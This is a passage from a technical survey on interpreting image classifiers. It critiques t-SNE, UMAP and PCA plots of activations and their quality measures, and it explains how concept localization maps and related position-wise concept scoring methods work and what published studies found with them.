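The fourth measure, distance correlation, is the ordinary correlation between all the pairwise distances in the layer and the corresponding distances on the plot. It is 0.70 for the ten pairs here.

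The example also shows that ranks can stay the same when distances change a lot. E is the outlier, yet its row contains no mistake, because A is its nearest neighbour both in the layer and on the line. The distance between them, however, shrinks from 6.0 in the layer to 0.5 on the line.

Each measure supports a different kind of statement about a plot:

| Statement about the plot | Measure that bears on it |
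|---|---|
| Images next to each other are similar in the layer | Trustworthiness at a small $k$ |
| Images that are similar in the layer are all in one place | Continuity |
| The closest points are the image's closest matches | Neighbour overlap |
| The cat cluster is nearer to the dogs than to the trucks | Distance correlation |

*In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) describes trustworthiness at small $k$ as particularly important for interpreting a plot, and continuity as somewhat less important.

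A silhouette score computed only on the plot can't show that classes are separate in the original space, since t-SNE can produce the same plot from strongly and weakly separated data. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes two measures, label-trustworthiness and label-continuity, in which separation on the plot raises the score only if the classes are also separate in the original space. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) develops a Gap Index for distortion in the empty areas of a plot, which the usual measures don't cover.

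A good score is hard to define. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) ask what a stress of 0.2 means, where stress adds up the squared differences between original and plotted distances. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a 2025 review by Cyril de Bodt and twenty colleagues, explains that the best possible score for a given data set is usually unknown. The measures are therefore more useful for comparing plots of the same activations. In the review's comparison of six methods on four data sets, t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce all the original distances, had the highest distance correlations.

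### Checks on the activations themselves

To find out whether a hidden layer separates two groups of images, an analyst can train a linear probe on the layer's activations and test it on new images, without needing a plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) suggests training a classifier on the full data for this kind of question, because a projection discards information.

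One can also compute the silhouette score in the layer, but it compares distances between images rather than measuring how well a classifier can separate the groups. In the earlier example of a layer with 2,000 channels, two images are about 63 units apart if they belong to the same group and 66 if they don't, so the silhouette score is only about 0.05. Yet a suitable linear classifier would make practically no errors, because the group centres are 20 units apart and the images vary by only 1 unit along the line between them. The clusters on a plot can therefore be real even if the silhouette score in the layer is low, but high probe accuracy isn't evidence that the gap between them is as wide as it looks.

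If expected clusters are missing, the cause may be the activations, the settings or the layout. Van der Hoorn and colleagues separate these causes by examining the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any points. For each image, they compute a precision, the share of its total link weight that goes to images with the same label. In the UMAP example with link weights of 1, 0.414 and 0.171, if the two nearest neighbours of a cat are cats and the third is a dog, the precision is 1.414/1.585 = 0.89. If the dog is the nearest instead, the precision is 0.37. A second score, recall, reflects how many of the images with the same label are linked to the image. Recall is needed because a very small neighbourhood can have high precision and still break a class into pieces. No layout can recover expected groups that are missing from the graph. If the groups are in the graph but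 not in the plot, the layout is the cause.

Controls show what a plot would look like if the network had learned nothing relevant. The easiest is to shuffle the labels. With standard t-SNE and UMAP, this only recolours the points, but it shows how well labels would match the layout by chance. The true labels can be compared with 999 shuffles, for example, and meaningless labels would score higher than all of them only once in 1,000 times. Supervised UMAP uses the labels to position the points, so the labels have to be shuffled before making the projection.

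Beating shuffled labels is easy, because even raw pixels contain information about the class. An untrained network with the same architecture is a stricter control. In Rauber and colleagues' work, the digit classes already separated well in such a network, so only the improvement over it could be due to training. To test for clusters without labels, one can shuffle each channel's values separately among the images. This keeps each channel's range of values but removes the patterns across channels, so any clusters that remain come from single channels or from the projection method.

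### Stable plots of noise

Repeating a projection with different random seeds shows which features depend on the method's random choices. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 data sets, 1,000 times each for those with fewer than 100,000 points and fewer times for larger ones. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled each plot to fit the first one and measured the remaining difference.

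The size of this difference varied greatly between data sets. On a set of points arranged in three-dimensional circles, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts with identical data and settings could count different numbers of clusters. Nylund and colleagues propose plotting each point's median position over many aligned runs. For the circles, this made the clusters in the original data visible.

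The opposite problem appeared with points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters. UMAP showed denser and emptier areas caused by chance irregularities in the sample. These areas were nearly the same in every run, and the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run. A new seed changes UMAP's random choices but not the sample, so every run starts from the same irregularities. Agreement between seeds is therefore not evidence that a pattern would appear in other data from the same source.

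To expose such patterns, Nylund and colleagues changed the data slightly before each run by adding random noise or leaving out some points. Noise of 1% or 5% of the data's standard deviation reduced the false structure with little effect on the quality measures. With more noise, or when they left points out, the median plots preserved neighbours less well but generally did better on several measures of clusters and overall distances. They also tried five ways of showing the variation, including ellipses around each point and small plots side by side, but have not yet tested which help readers.

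An analyst can often check a classifier's projection by running a fresh set of test images through the network, which is a better test than adding noise. A cluster that appears in both the original and the fresh set can't be an accident of one sample, though it could still be an artefact of the projection method.

The settings should be varied as well as the seeds. The review by de Bodt and colleagues recommends trying several methods and neighbourhood sizes, reporting the range, and including alternative plots as supplementary material.

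### How researchers use the plots

Jeon and colleagues examined 136 papers on visual analytics, the design of interactive tools for exploring data. In the 2026 version of their study, t-SNE appears in 75 of these papers and UMAP in 31. They sorted the papers' uses into seven tasks and used earlier evaluations to judge which methods suit each task. They rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They recommend PCA or MDS for comparing distances between points or clusters, cluster density or class separability.

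In these papers, researchers mostly chose suitable methods for the first group of tasks, but did so much less often for the second. Class separability matters most here because it is the task researchers commonly have in mind when using a projection to explain how a classifier distinguishes its classes. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP are good at showing which classes mix but exaggerate the distance between classes.

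Their rating for outliers is harder to accept. It relies partly on a user study in which people found outliers most successfully with t-SNE and UMAP. But Bergam and colleagues showed that both methods can hide outliers, which people can't find however well they read the plot.

About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use projections. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to make the plot attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated groups, and four did so without understanding what the settings do. Three chose UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. One had followed an advisor's recommendation. Choosing settings because they produce neat clusters is a serious problem when a paper reports those clusters as its finding.

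The team then asked eight specialists why years of published warnings had made so little difference. Five blamed the polished software available for t-SNE and UMAP, because alternatives are harder to find and run. Two suspected that people are naturally drawn to clearly separated clusters, which these methods exaggerate.

Cashman and colleagues examined 71 papers from outside computer science, in biology, chemistry, physics and business. PCA was by far the most common method. In their text, 65% of the papers compared several clusters, 48% gave a meaning to whole regions or axes of the plot, and only 7% discussed outliers. Many researchers used the plot to confirm something they already expected. One team, for example, measured honey with an electronic "tongue" and took the separate clusters on a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify the flowers the honey came from.

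The two surveys also found frequent misreadings, such as treating the distance between clusters as meaningful in plots that don't preserve it. Some researchers ran statistical tests on the projected coordinates, and many papers left out the settings. Neither survey sampled papers on inspecting image classifiers, so the rate of misuse there is unknown.

### Letting software choose the projection

Jeon and colleagues propose software that would select a projection method and settings to suit the user's task, possibly through a language model with access to a knowledge base on projections. Two of the researchers they interviewed had already asked ChatGPT which method to use, and it suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA.

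They see a drawback in automating too much. Someone who never chooses a setting has little reason to learn what it does, and will be less able to recognise a badly made plot, including one in someone else's paper. Full automation also produces a single "best" plot, when much of the insight comes from comparing several. They therefore want the user to make the final decision and the software to adapt its warnings to how much the user knows, although there is no reliable way yet to measure that.

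Automation also makes the quality measures a weaker check. If a program tries 200 settings and keeps the plot with the highest trustworthiness, the score is high partly because the program searched for it. Another measure, or new images, would be a fairer test. For now, Jeon and colleagues recommend a manual routine in which the analyst decides on the task, picks a method and a measure that match it, tunes the settings with that measure, and then marks the points that the plot still misplaces.

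### The elephant in the cell data

Cell biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot every cell as a point. The tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* called UMAP best practice for exploring such data when there is no particular biological question. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) instead called the plots counter-productive for exploration.

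Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest in the gene data. The average Jaccard distance, the share of cells on either list that are not on both, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. The plot also failed to preserve distances. They picked out small groups of cells that were all equally close together and others that were all equally far apart, and the two kinds looked the same on the plot.

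Chari and Pachter then built a neural network, Picasso, that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant. By their measures, the elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better. They concluded that the shapes on t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024). They reproduced the scores but objected that both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. When they checked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the plot were of its own type, t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90% on all three data sets, while the elephant and PCA scored below 62%. t-SNE and UMAP also kept at least 15% of the original ten neighbours, compared with less than 5% for the elephant and PCA. Most of the cell types came from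 clustering the same gene data, which could favour methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

The two sides partly agree. Even in the reply, every method kept fewer than 40% of the original neighbours, and both sides advise against calculating anything from the plotted positions. They disagree on one measurement. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predicted its label less well on the plot than in more dimensions, whereas Lause and colleagues found that the plot did as well or better. They used partly different data and different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10), so neither result rules out the other.

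The elephant plot shows that distance-based scores can't validate a t-SNE or UMAP plot. It doesn't show that t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary, because they place cells of the same type together much more often than the elephant plot does.

Researchers still disagree about using the plots for exploration. De Bodt and colleagues argue in their review that the plots, like microscopes, can show researchers something they weren't looking for, provided that the researchers then test it by other means. They add that clustering algorithms also involve subjective choices and may distort data even more, yet attract less criticism. Chari and Pachter object that users can't tell which features of a plot are distortions unless they already know the data, so they end up exploring the method and the data at once. The review is not neutral, since Kobak, who co-wrote the reply, and McInnes, who co-developed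 UMAP, are among its authors.

### From cells to classifier activations

The geometric problems apply to any high-dimensional vectors. Chari and Pachter also plotted a standard set of handwritten digits and found some mixed into the clusters of other digits, although classifiers can tell them apart accurately in more dimensions. In another test, they used UMAP to add uniformly random points to an existing plot of cells, and the points took on a structure much like that of the cells. Out-of-distribution images added to a plot of training images could look in-distribution for the same reason.

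Their warning about circular evidence also applies to image classifiers. Common software for cell data uses one neighbour graph both to find clusters and to draw the plot, so the plot can't independently confirm the clusters. The same is true if someone clusters a layer's activations and then colours a UMAP plot by cluster.

People usually label photographs by looking at them, so checking a projection against image classes avoids the circularity of checking it against cell types found by clustering. But the classifier was trained on those classes, so their separation in its last layer mainly confirms that training worked. A plot is more informative when it shows labels that training didn't use, such as the camera or the presence of a ruler.

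Gene measurements also contain random error, whereas a trained network normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same image. Differences between two activations therefore come from what the network computed, even if most have nothing to do with the class. A projection that suppresses them may hide something the class score depends on.

Anyone following the advice to use PCA for distances between clusters needs to check how much of the variance the first two components hold. The review's example closest to network activations is a set of 485,900 encyclopedia paragraphs, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The first two components held less than 7% of the variance there, compared with about 49% in the review's two cell data sets. PCA and MDS gave blurred plots of the paragraphs, while t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters that matched topics. If the first two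 components hold similarly little of the variance in a layer's activations, an analyst can skip the plot and directly compute the distances between class averages, of which there are only 45 for ten classes.

False leads are also much faster to follow up with a classifier. A biologist who suspects that a plot has revealed a new cell type may need months of laboratory work to check, whereas someone inspecting a classifier can edit a photograph and run the network again in seconds.

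## How concept localization maps work and what they found

The more successful kind of concept localization map (CLM) also works by editing a photograph and running the classifier again. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues introduced the term in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020), with fields such as skin cancer diagnosis in mind. A doctor may want to know whether a network that has learned a sign of disease also finds it in the right part of the image.

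Computing a CLM requires a trained classifier, one of its layers, and a concept activation vector (CAV) $v_C$. For an image $x$ with activation $a(x)$ at that layer, the concept score is $g_C(x) = v_C \cdot a(x) + b$. Lucieri and colleagues replaced the class score used in ordinary attribution maps with this concept score, so in principle any attribution method can produce a CLM. They tried one method that covers parts of the image, called p-CLM (for "perturbation"), and two that use gradients, called g-CLM.

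### p-CLM: covering the image patch by patch

p-CLM places a black square 30 pixels wide in a corner of the image, runs the network and records the concept score. It then moves the square by 10 pixels and repeats the measurement, row by row, across the whole image. The effect of the patch at position $p$ is the drop in the score:

$$\Delta_p = g_C(x) - g_C(x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is the image with the patch in place. Suppose the score for "star" is 2.0 on the whole image, 0.3 with the star covered and 1.9 with an empty corner covered. The drops are 1.7 and 0.1, so the map is bright at the star and dark in the corner.

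In an image 224 pixels wide, the square's left edge can be at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 190, which makes 20 positions per row. With 20 rows, the network runs 400 times, plus once for the unaltered image. Moving the square one pixel at a time would give a finer map but take 38,025 runs. The same 400 runs work for any number of concepts in a layer, because each additional concept needs only another dot product with the recorded activations.

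This method can locate a concept even from pooled activations. Covering the star still changes the averaged activations, and the person running the test knows which part of the image the patch covered.

The maps are coarse. A shape 10 pixels wide overlaps three or four neighbouring patch positions in each direction, and together those patches span 50 or 60 pixels, so the map shows a blob several times as wide as the shape.

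A black square also adds sharp edges that the training images may lack, and the network can respond to the square itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. On a portrait, for example, a black square over a bald forehead might resemble dark hair. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that covered images differ from those the network was trained on, and suggest filling the gap with plausible content instead.

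### g-CLM: gradients of selected channels

g-CLM first selects the numbers in the activation that matter most to the CAV. It keeps those whose weights are above the 90th percentile in absolute size, which leaves about 205 of the 2,048 numbers in a pooled ResNet-50 activation. It then makes 15 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and computes how strongly each pixel affects the selected numbers. Gradients for a single image tend to be speckled, and combining several noisy copies smooths the result.

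Let $G_j$ be the gradient at one pixel in copy $j$. The two versions of g-CLM combine the copies in different ways:

$$m_{\text{SG-SQ}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15} G_j^2, \qquad m_{\text{VarGrad}} = \mathrm{Var}(G_1, \dots, G_{15})$$

The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so the two maps differ much only where the average gradient is far from zero. A pixel with a gradient of 3 in every copy gets 9 from the average of the squares and 0 from the variance. If the gradient swings between 3 and −3, both formulas give about 9. Neither map shows the direction of a pixel's effect, because both discard the gradient's sign.

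A weakness of the paper's formula is that the CAV's weights determine which channels g-CLM keeps but do not enter the gradient. Suppose that g-CLM keeps two channels, with weights of 0.8 and −0.8, and adds up their gradients. A pixel that raises both channels by 1 leaves the concept score unchanged, since 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, but its summed gradient is 2, so it appears bright. A pixel that raises the first channel by 1 and lowers the second by 1 changes the score by 1.6, but its summed gradient is 0. So g-CLM marks regions that affect the channels most important to the CAV, and these may differ from the regions that affect the concept score.

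An earlier method avoids this problem by differentiating the concept score itself. *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (Brocki and Chung, 2019) applied it to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The concept vector was the average activation for images with an attribute minus the average for images without it. The images came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for attributes such as smiling or wearing a hat.

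Brocki and Chung also found that gradient maps can miss dark objects. They inserted blue squares into some portraits and black squares into others. For both colours, the concept score clearly separated pictures with a square from those without one. The maps highlighted the blue squares but only parts of the black squares' edges, so the fault lay in the gradients. If a gradient map doesn't highlight an object, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network ignores it. The maps could also highlight unrelated areas. One map for "wearing hat" also highlighted teeth and part of a racket.

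### SCDB: artificial images with known answers

Scoring a CLM requires knowing where the concept is in the image. Lucieri and colleagues therefore created the Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB), a set of artificial images loosely modelled on skin lesions. Each image has a black background and a large shape of random colour, size and orientation, which represents the lesion. Smaller shapes inside it represent the signs a dermatologist would look for. These are partly transparent and may overlap. Other random shapes outside the large one serve as distractions.

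Combinations of small shapes determine the class:

| Class | Any one of these combinations is enough |
|---|---|
| C1 | hexagon and star; ellipse and star; triangle, ellipse and star marker |
| C2 | pentagon and tripod; star and tripod; rectangle, star and star marker |

A star marker is a different shape from a star. Stars occur in combinations for both classes, so a network that detects only stars can't solve the task. Eight of the ten concepts appear in the rules, and the other two, the cross and the line, are unrelated to the class.

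The set has 7,500 images for training and testing classifiers and another 6,000 for training CAVs. Each concept in an image has a mask, which is the smallest circle that encloses the shape.

SCDB is an unusually easy test for p-CLM. A black patch on the empty black background doesn't change the image, so the concept score stays the same and the map must be dark there. In a photograph of skin or a face, a black patch changes the image almost anywhere.

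### Localization accuracy on three networks

Lucieri and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and SE-ResNeXt-50 on SCDB. VGG16 is an older and simpler convolutional network, while SE-ResNeXt-50 is a more complex relative of ResNet-50. They made maps from three or four layers of each network, marked the pixels above the 98th percentile of each map, and compared them with the masks using three measures:

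- Recall is the share of the mask that the map marks.
- Precision is the share of the marked pixels that lie inside the mask.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap divided by the total area that the mask and the marked pixels cover together.

p-CLM did best on all three networks. Its highest average recall over the ten concepts was 68%, compared with 38% for g-CLM with squared gradients and 36% for VarGrad. Randomly chosen pixels would have a recall of about 2%, so even the gradient maps carried a good deal of information about location. Most of the concepts that matter for the class had a recall above 80% with p-CLM, which means that the others must have been well below the average.

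The example maps gave the same impression. p-CLM could separate overlapping shapes, whereas g-CLM often highlighted other small shapes as well as the right one. For some concepts, g-CLM failed on nearly every example.

The highest IoU was only 26%, also with p-CLM. Lucieri and colleagues call IoU an imperfect measure here because the gradient maps are sparse and the p-CLM maps are coarse. The method of marking pixels also limits the score, no matter how good the map is.

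### What the percentile cut does to the scores

Cutting every map at its 98th percentile marks the brightest 2% of its pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 1,000 pixels, whatever the size of the concept. A concept that covers more than 1,000 pixels can't have a recall of 100%, and one that covers fewer can't have a precision of 100%:

| Area of the concept | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision | Highest possible IoU |
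|---|---|---|---|
| 250 pixels | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 500 pixels | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 pixels | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The same limits apply at other image sizes if the concept's size is measured as a share of the image. A concept that fills 5% of an image of any size has a recall of at most 40%.

The published averages suggest that in SCDB the cut lowered precision and IoU much more than recall. If a recall of 68% and an IoU of 26% came from one typical image, the marked area would be about 2.3 times as large as the concept. About 30% of the marked pixels would lie inside the mask, and even a perfect map would have an IoU of 44%. On a 224-pixel image, the concept would be the size of a circle about 24 pixels across. This is a rough estimate, since averages over many images don't combine exactly. With larger concepts, such as a hat in a portrait,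 the limit on recall would matter more.

Differences between concepts are therefore hard to interpret. If hexagons had a higher IoU than crosses, the network might represent hexagons better, or hexagons might cover an area closer to 2% of the image.

The circular masks may explain part of p-CLM's lead. The cut does not, because it marks the same share of pixels for every method. A line 50 pixels long and 3 pixels wide covers 150 pixels, but its circular mask covers about 1,960. If a map marked 1,000 pixels, with 150 exactly on the line and the other 850 outside the circle, its recall would be 8%. A round blob of 1,000 pixels in the middle of the circle would have a recall of 51%, although most of it would lie beside the line. The masks therefore favour the broad blobs of p-CLM over the fine, scattered marks of g-CLM.

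A more serious problem is that the cut marks 1,000 pixels even when the concept is absent. If covering a patch never changes the score for "star" by more than 0.05, the cut still keeps the brightest 2% of the map, and the result looks just like a map in which covering the star lowered the score by 1.7. Lucieri and colleagues scored only images that contain the concept, so their results don't show how often a map marks a concept that isn't there. They did include images in which the CAV missed a concept that was present, which makes the test stricter in that respect.

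A fixed threshold on the drop in the score would solve this problem. One could measure the largest drops in images without stars and mark a pixel in a new image only if its drop exceeds nearly all of them. Some maps would then be empty, which is correct when an image has no stars.

### Does a better map mean a better representation?

Maps from the more complex networks matched the masks better, and Lucieri and colleagues concluded that SE-ResNeXt-50 represents the concepts most accurately. They supported this with the accuracy of the linear concept classifiers at each network's last pooling layer. But the published accuracies run the other way:

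| | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | SE-ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the two classes | 97.5% | 93.5% | 95.6% |
| Average accuracy on the concepts | 85.7% | 81.1% | 72.8% |

SE-ResNeXt-50 has the lowest concept accuracy of the three models but the best maps. Lucieri and colleagues kept both the figures and the claim in a revised version. The second row would match the text if its order were reversed, so it may contain a simple mistake, but the paper doesn't confirm or rule this out.

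If the figures are right, a layer from which a concept is harder to read can still produce better maps. This is possible because concept accuracy depends on whether the score separates images with a star from images without one, while a map depends on how the score changes within a single image. If a CAV responds to stars but also varies a lot with the colour of the large shape, it will misclassify many images, but covering the star will still lower its score.

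The comparison between networks also uses different kinds of pooling layer. In the standard designs, VGG16's last pooling layer keeps a 7 by 7 grid of positions with 512 channels, while the last pooling layer of the other two networks averages over all positions. A linear classifier therefore has up to 25,088 numbers to work with for VGG16, compared with 2,048 for the other two. This may partly explain the differences in concept accuracy. Three networks that differ in many ways are also too few to show that complexity improves localization.

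### Lipstick, sideburns, baldness and hats

Lucieri and colleagues then applied CLMs to CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people and 40 yes-or-no labels per photograph. They trained SE-ResNeXt-50 to predict the gender label, and it was correct for 98.6% of the test images. CelebA has no masks for its attributes, so they judged the maps by eye.

The p-CLM maps for "lipstick" reliably marked the lips, while the g-CLM maps often marked the cheeks as well. The p-CLM result is good evidence that the concept score depends on the mouth area. This is useful because people who wear lipstick in these photographs often wear other make-up too, an overlap that Brocki and Chung mention as a difficulty in the same data. The map does not show that the score responds to lipstick itself, and Lucieri and colleagues think the network more likely learned the difference between typical female and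 male lips. One could test this with two photographs of the same person, one with lipstick and one without.

The maps for "sideburns" marked beards in general, never sideburns specifically. The maps for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely distinguished the two. Yet the linear classifiers for all three concepts were more than 80% accurate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of pictures with sideburns also show a beard, compared with 20% of those without. A classifier labeled "sideburns" that detects only beards would then be right 85% of the time on a set where half the pictures show sideburns. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) examines a related problem in networks that predict concepts first and then use them to predict the class. It shows mathematically that correlations between concepts can make such a network predict a concept from parts of the image outside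 that concept's region.

The sideburns case is the strongest argument for making CLMs, because the maps revealed a mislabelled CAV that would have seemed adequate from its accuracy alone. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network very likely learned a general representation of facial hair, since distinguishing styles would not help it predict gender. This is plausible, but the maps show only what this CAV responds to. The layer may also contain a direction for sideburns that the example pictures failed to isolate. One could test this by training a new CAV on pictures of men with sideburns but no beard and men with a beard but no sideburns.

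The p-CLM maps for "bald" were almost perfect, marking the forehead and the bald parts of the head, while g-CLM consistently failed. But the concept classifier often mistook hats for baldness. A simple explanation would be that the CAV responds to the absence of visible hair on top of the head, since a hat also hides hair. A map for "no visible hair" would look the same as a map for "bald" in pictures of bald people, so the good maps don't show which of the two the CAV responds to.

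Lucieri and colleagues also think this case shows that the network learned an intermediate feature strongly correlated with gender. The maps support the claim that the layer encodes such a feature, but not the claim that the classifier uses it.

The maps for "hat" were poor, which Lucieri and colleagues take as proof that the network had difficulty learning the concept. The patches may instead have been too small. A hat in a 224-pixel portrait might cover 120 by 60 pixels, or 7,200 in all, and a patch covers only 900 of them. If the network can recognise the hat from the remaining seven eighths, no single patch will lower the score much, and the brightest spots on the map will come from small score changes elsewhere. Larger patches would show whether this is what happened.

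In Brocki and Chung's example, the map did highlight the hat clearly. Their network had to encode hats to reconstruct the whole picture, whereas predicting gender is less likely to require that information. But they also used a different kind of map and showed the images with the highest concept scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about the gender classifier.

### CLMs for skin lesions

The main later use of CLMs is in dermatology, the field that inspired SCDB. *ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that explains a neural network's diagnosis of melanoma or a harmless mole. The program computes scores for signs dermatologists look for, such as streaks or a pigment network (a mesh of brown lines). It then turns the scores into a sentence about the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and can show a CLM for each sign.

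The program uses a modified p-CLM. It blurs a patch of the image instead of covering it with a black square, and fades the blur out towards its edges so that the altered image has no sharp borders. It trains each CAV 200 times and averages the results to get more stable directions.

Lucieri and colleagues had region annotations for only two signs in each of two public data sets, so they assessed the maps by eye. Some maps matched the annotations very well, but most marked slightly different regions. They argue that many of these regions could plausibly count as part of the sign, which may be true, since dermatologists disagree about where such signs begin and end. But this standard leaves few ways for a map to fail, because one that doesn't match the annotation can still be called plausible. Some maps also had scattered spots outside the lesion, which Lucieri and colleagues attribute to noise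 in the method.

The percentile cut was also different, chosen by hand for each image to suit the size of the relevant region. This avoids marking 2% of the picture regardless of the sign's size, but the map then relies on knowing in advance how large the region should be, which nobody knows for a new patient.

The concept scores behind these maps were also weak. On images from the same sources as the CAVs' training data, the classifiers had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 59% for regression structures and 79% for pigment networks. On the two data sets with region annotations, the F1 scores were between 50% and 57%, which is close to guessing. Lucieri and colleagues blame different annotation standards and image artefacts. Since a map only shows where a score comes from, a map based on a score that barely detects streaks may match the annotated streaks by luck.

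*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) reports on an outside review of the program while it was still a prototype. In workshops, 35 experts, including doctors, ethicists and lawyers, discussed it with its developers. The paper notes that there had been no clinical trials and that the training images included no darker skin tones. The 2022 paper leaves testing by doctors in real clinics to future work. DFKI, the German research centre that develops the program, lists concept localization among the program's features, but it is still not known whether the maps help dermatologists make better diagnoses.

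### SCDB and the term in later work

SCDB and CelebA remain in use for testing CAVs. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, used both, and point to correlations in CelebA that can help to check a concept direction. For example, about 99.35% of the people with blond hair in CelebA don't wear a necktie. They found that TCAV scores, which relate a concept to a class, vary between repeated runs largely because of the type of linear classifier behind the CAV. The support vector machine, a common choice, was less stable than a method that computes the direction from how each channel varies with the concept label:

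$$v = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\, n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - \bar a)(t_i - \bar t)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of image $i$, $t_i$ is 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of these labels. A CLM depends on the same direction, though Aslam and colleagues did not make CLMs. Making the map with several CAVs for one concept would show which regions stay bright when the classifier changes.

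The name "concept localization map" now also covers heatmaps from networks built to detect concepts. In *ViConEx-Med*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) trained a vision transformer with a separate learned token for each concept, such as a colour within a skin lesion. In the network's last layers, each token collects information from the image patches, and the concept's map is based on the token's attention to each patch. Training requires only labels for whole images. To score the maps, Patrício and colleagues created SynSkin, a set of more than 10,000 artificial skin lesions with masks for six colours.

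These heatmaps are concept maps in the general sense, but they involve no CAV and no previously trained classifier. A good heatmap shows that the new network can find the colour red in a lesion. It doesn't show whether a different network, such as one a hospital already uses for diagnosis, encodes red, or where that network's signal for red comes from.

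## Other methods for locating a concept in an image

A CLM finds the source of a concept score by changing the image or by computing gradients back to its pixels. Scoring each position in a hidden layer separately is often simpler, since the activations of most hidden layers already form a grid of positions. Other methods search for recurring parts without being given a concept, or trace the evidence for a class through a chosen channel.

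### Scoring each position of a layer

Give each channel $c$ a weight $v_c$. The score at row $i$ and column $j$ is then a dot product between the weights and the numbers at that position:

$$m_{ij} = \sum_c v_c\, a_{ijc}$$

Suppose a layer has a 2 by 2 grid and two channels. One channel responds to fur and weakly to dry grass, and the other mostly to grass. A photograph with an animal in the top left corner and grass below it gives

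$$a_{\text{fur}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_{\text{grass}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a weight of 1 for the first channel and −1 for the second, the top left position scores 4 − 1 = 3, and the whole map is

$$m = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four scores average 0.25, and the pooled activation (1.25, 1) gives the same score, 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. So for a CAV trained on pooled activations, the map divides the image's concept score exactly among the positions, apart from the constant $b$.

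Network Dissection (2017) uses single channels as maps and compares each one with masks people have drawn around a concept. If we mark every position with a positive score, the fur channel marks both positions on the left. Only the upper one shows the animal, so the IoU is 0.5. Net2Vec (2018) learns a weight for every channel. With weights of 1 and −1, only the top left position has a positive score, and the IoU rises to 1.

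To learn the weights, Net2Vec enlarges the map to the size of the mask and squeezes each score into a value $q_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, give the objective for one image as

$$\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\alpha\, q_{ij}\, c_{ij} + (1-\alpha)(1-q_{ij})(1-c_{ij})\Big]$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and $\alpha$ is the share of the image outside the mask. If the concept covers 5% of the image, each concept pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel, so the fit can't succeed by marking nothing. They call this expression a loss to minimise, but it grows as the map and mask agree, so the fit has to maximise it.

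Mikriukov and colleagues compared these methods on six networks. In example maps from a late layer of EfficientNet, a small convolutional network, single channels gave the poorest results. Net2Vec did much better, but its results got worse when they limited it to 16 non-zero weights. Much of the useful information about these concepts was therefore spread over more than 16 channels.

Both methods need masks for every concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human annotators with other models. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model looks for them in the photographs. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and the attributes cover enough of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

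For each concept, ConEx takes 100 image segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts. It passes each segment through the network while masking everything outside it at every layer, because filling the surroundings with a plain colour would add artificial edges. The CAV is the average activation of the first group minus that of the second. Averaging the CAV over positions leaves one weight per channel, $w_h$, and the map is

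$$M_{ij} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max\big(0, \sum_h w_h a_{ijh}\big)}{n}\right)$$

The number $n$ is the highest value the same weights produce on the average activation of the concept's own segments.

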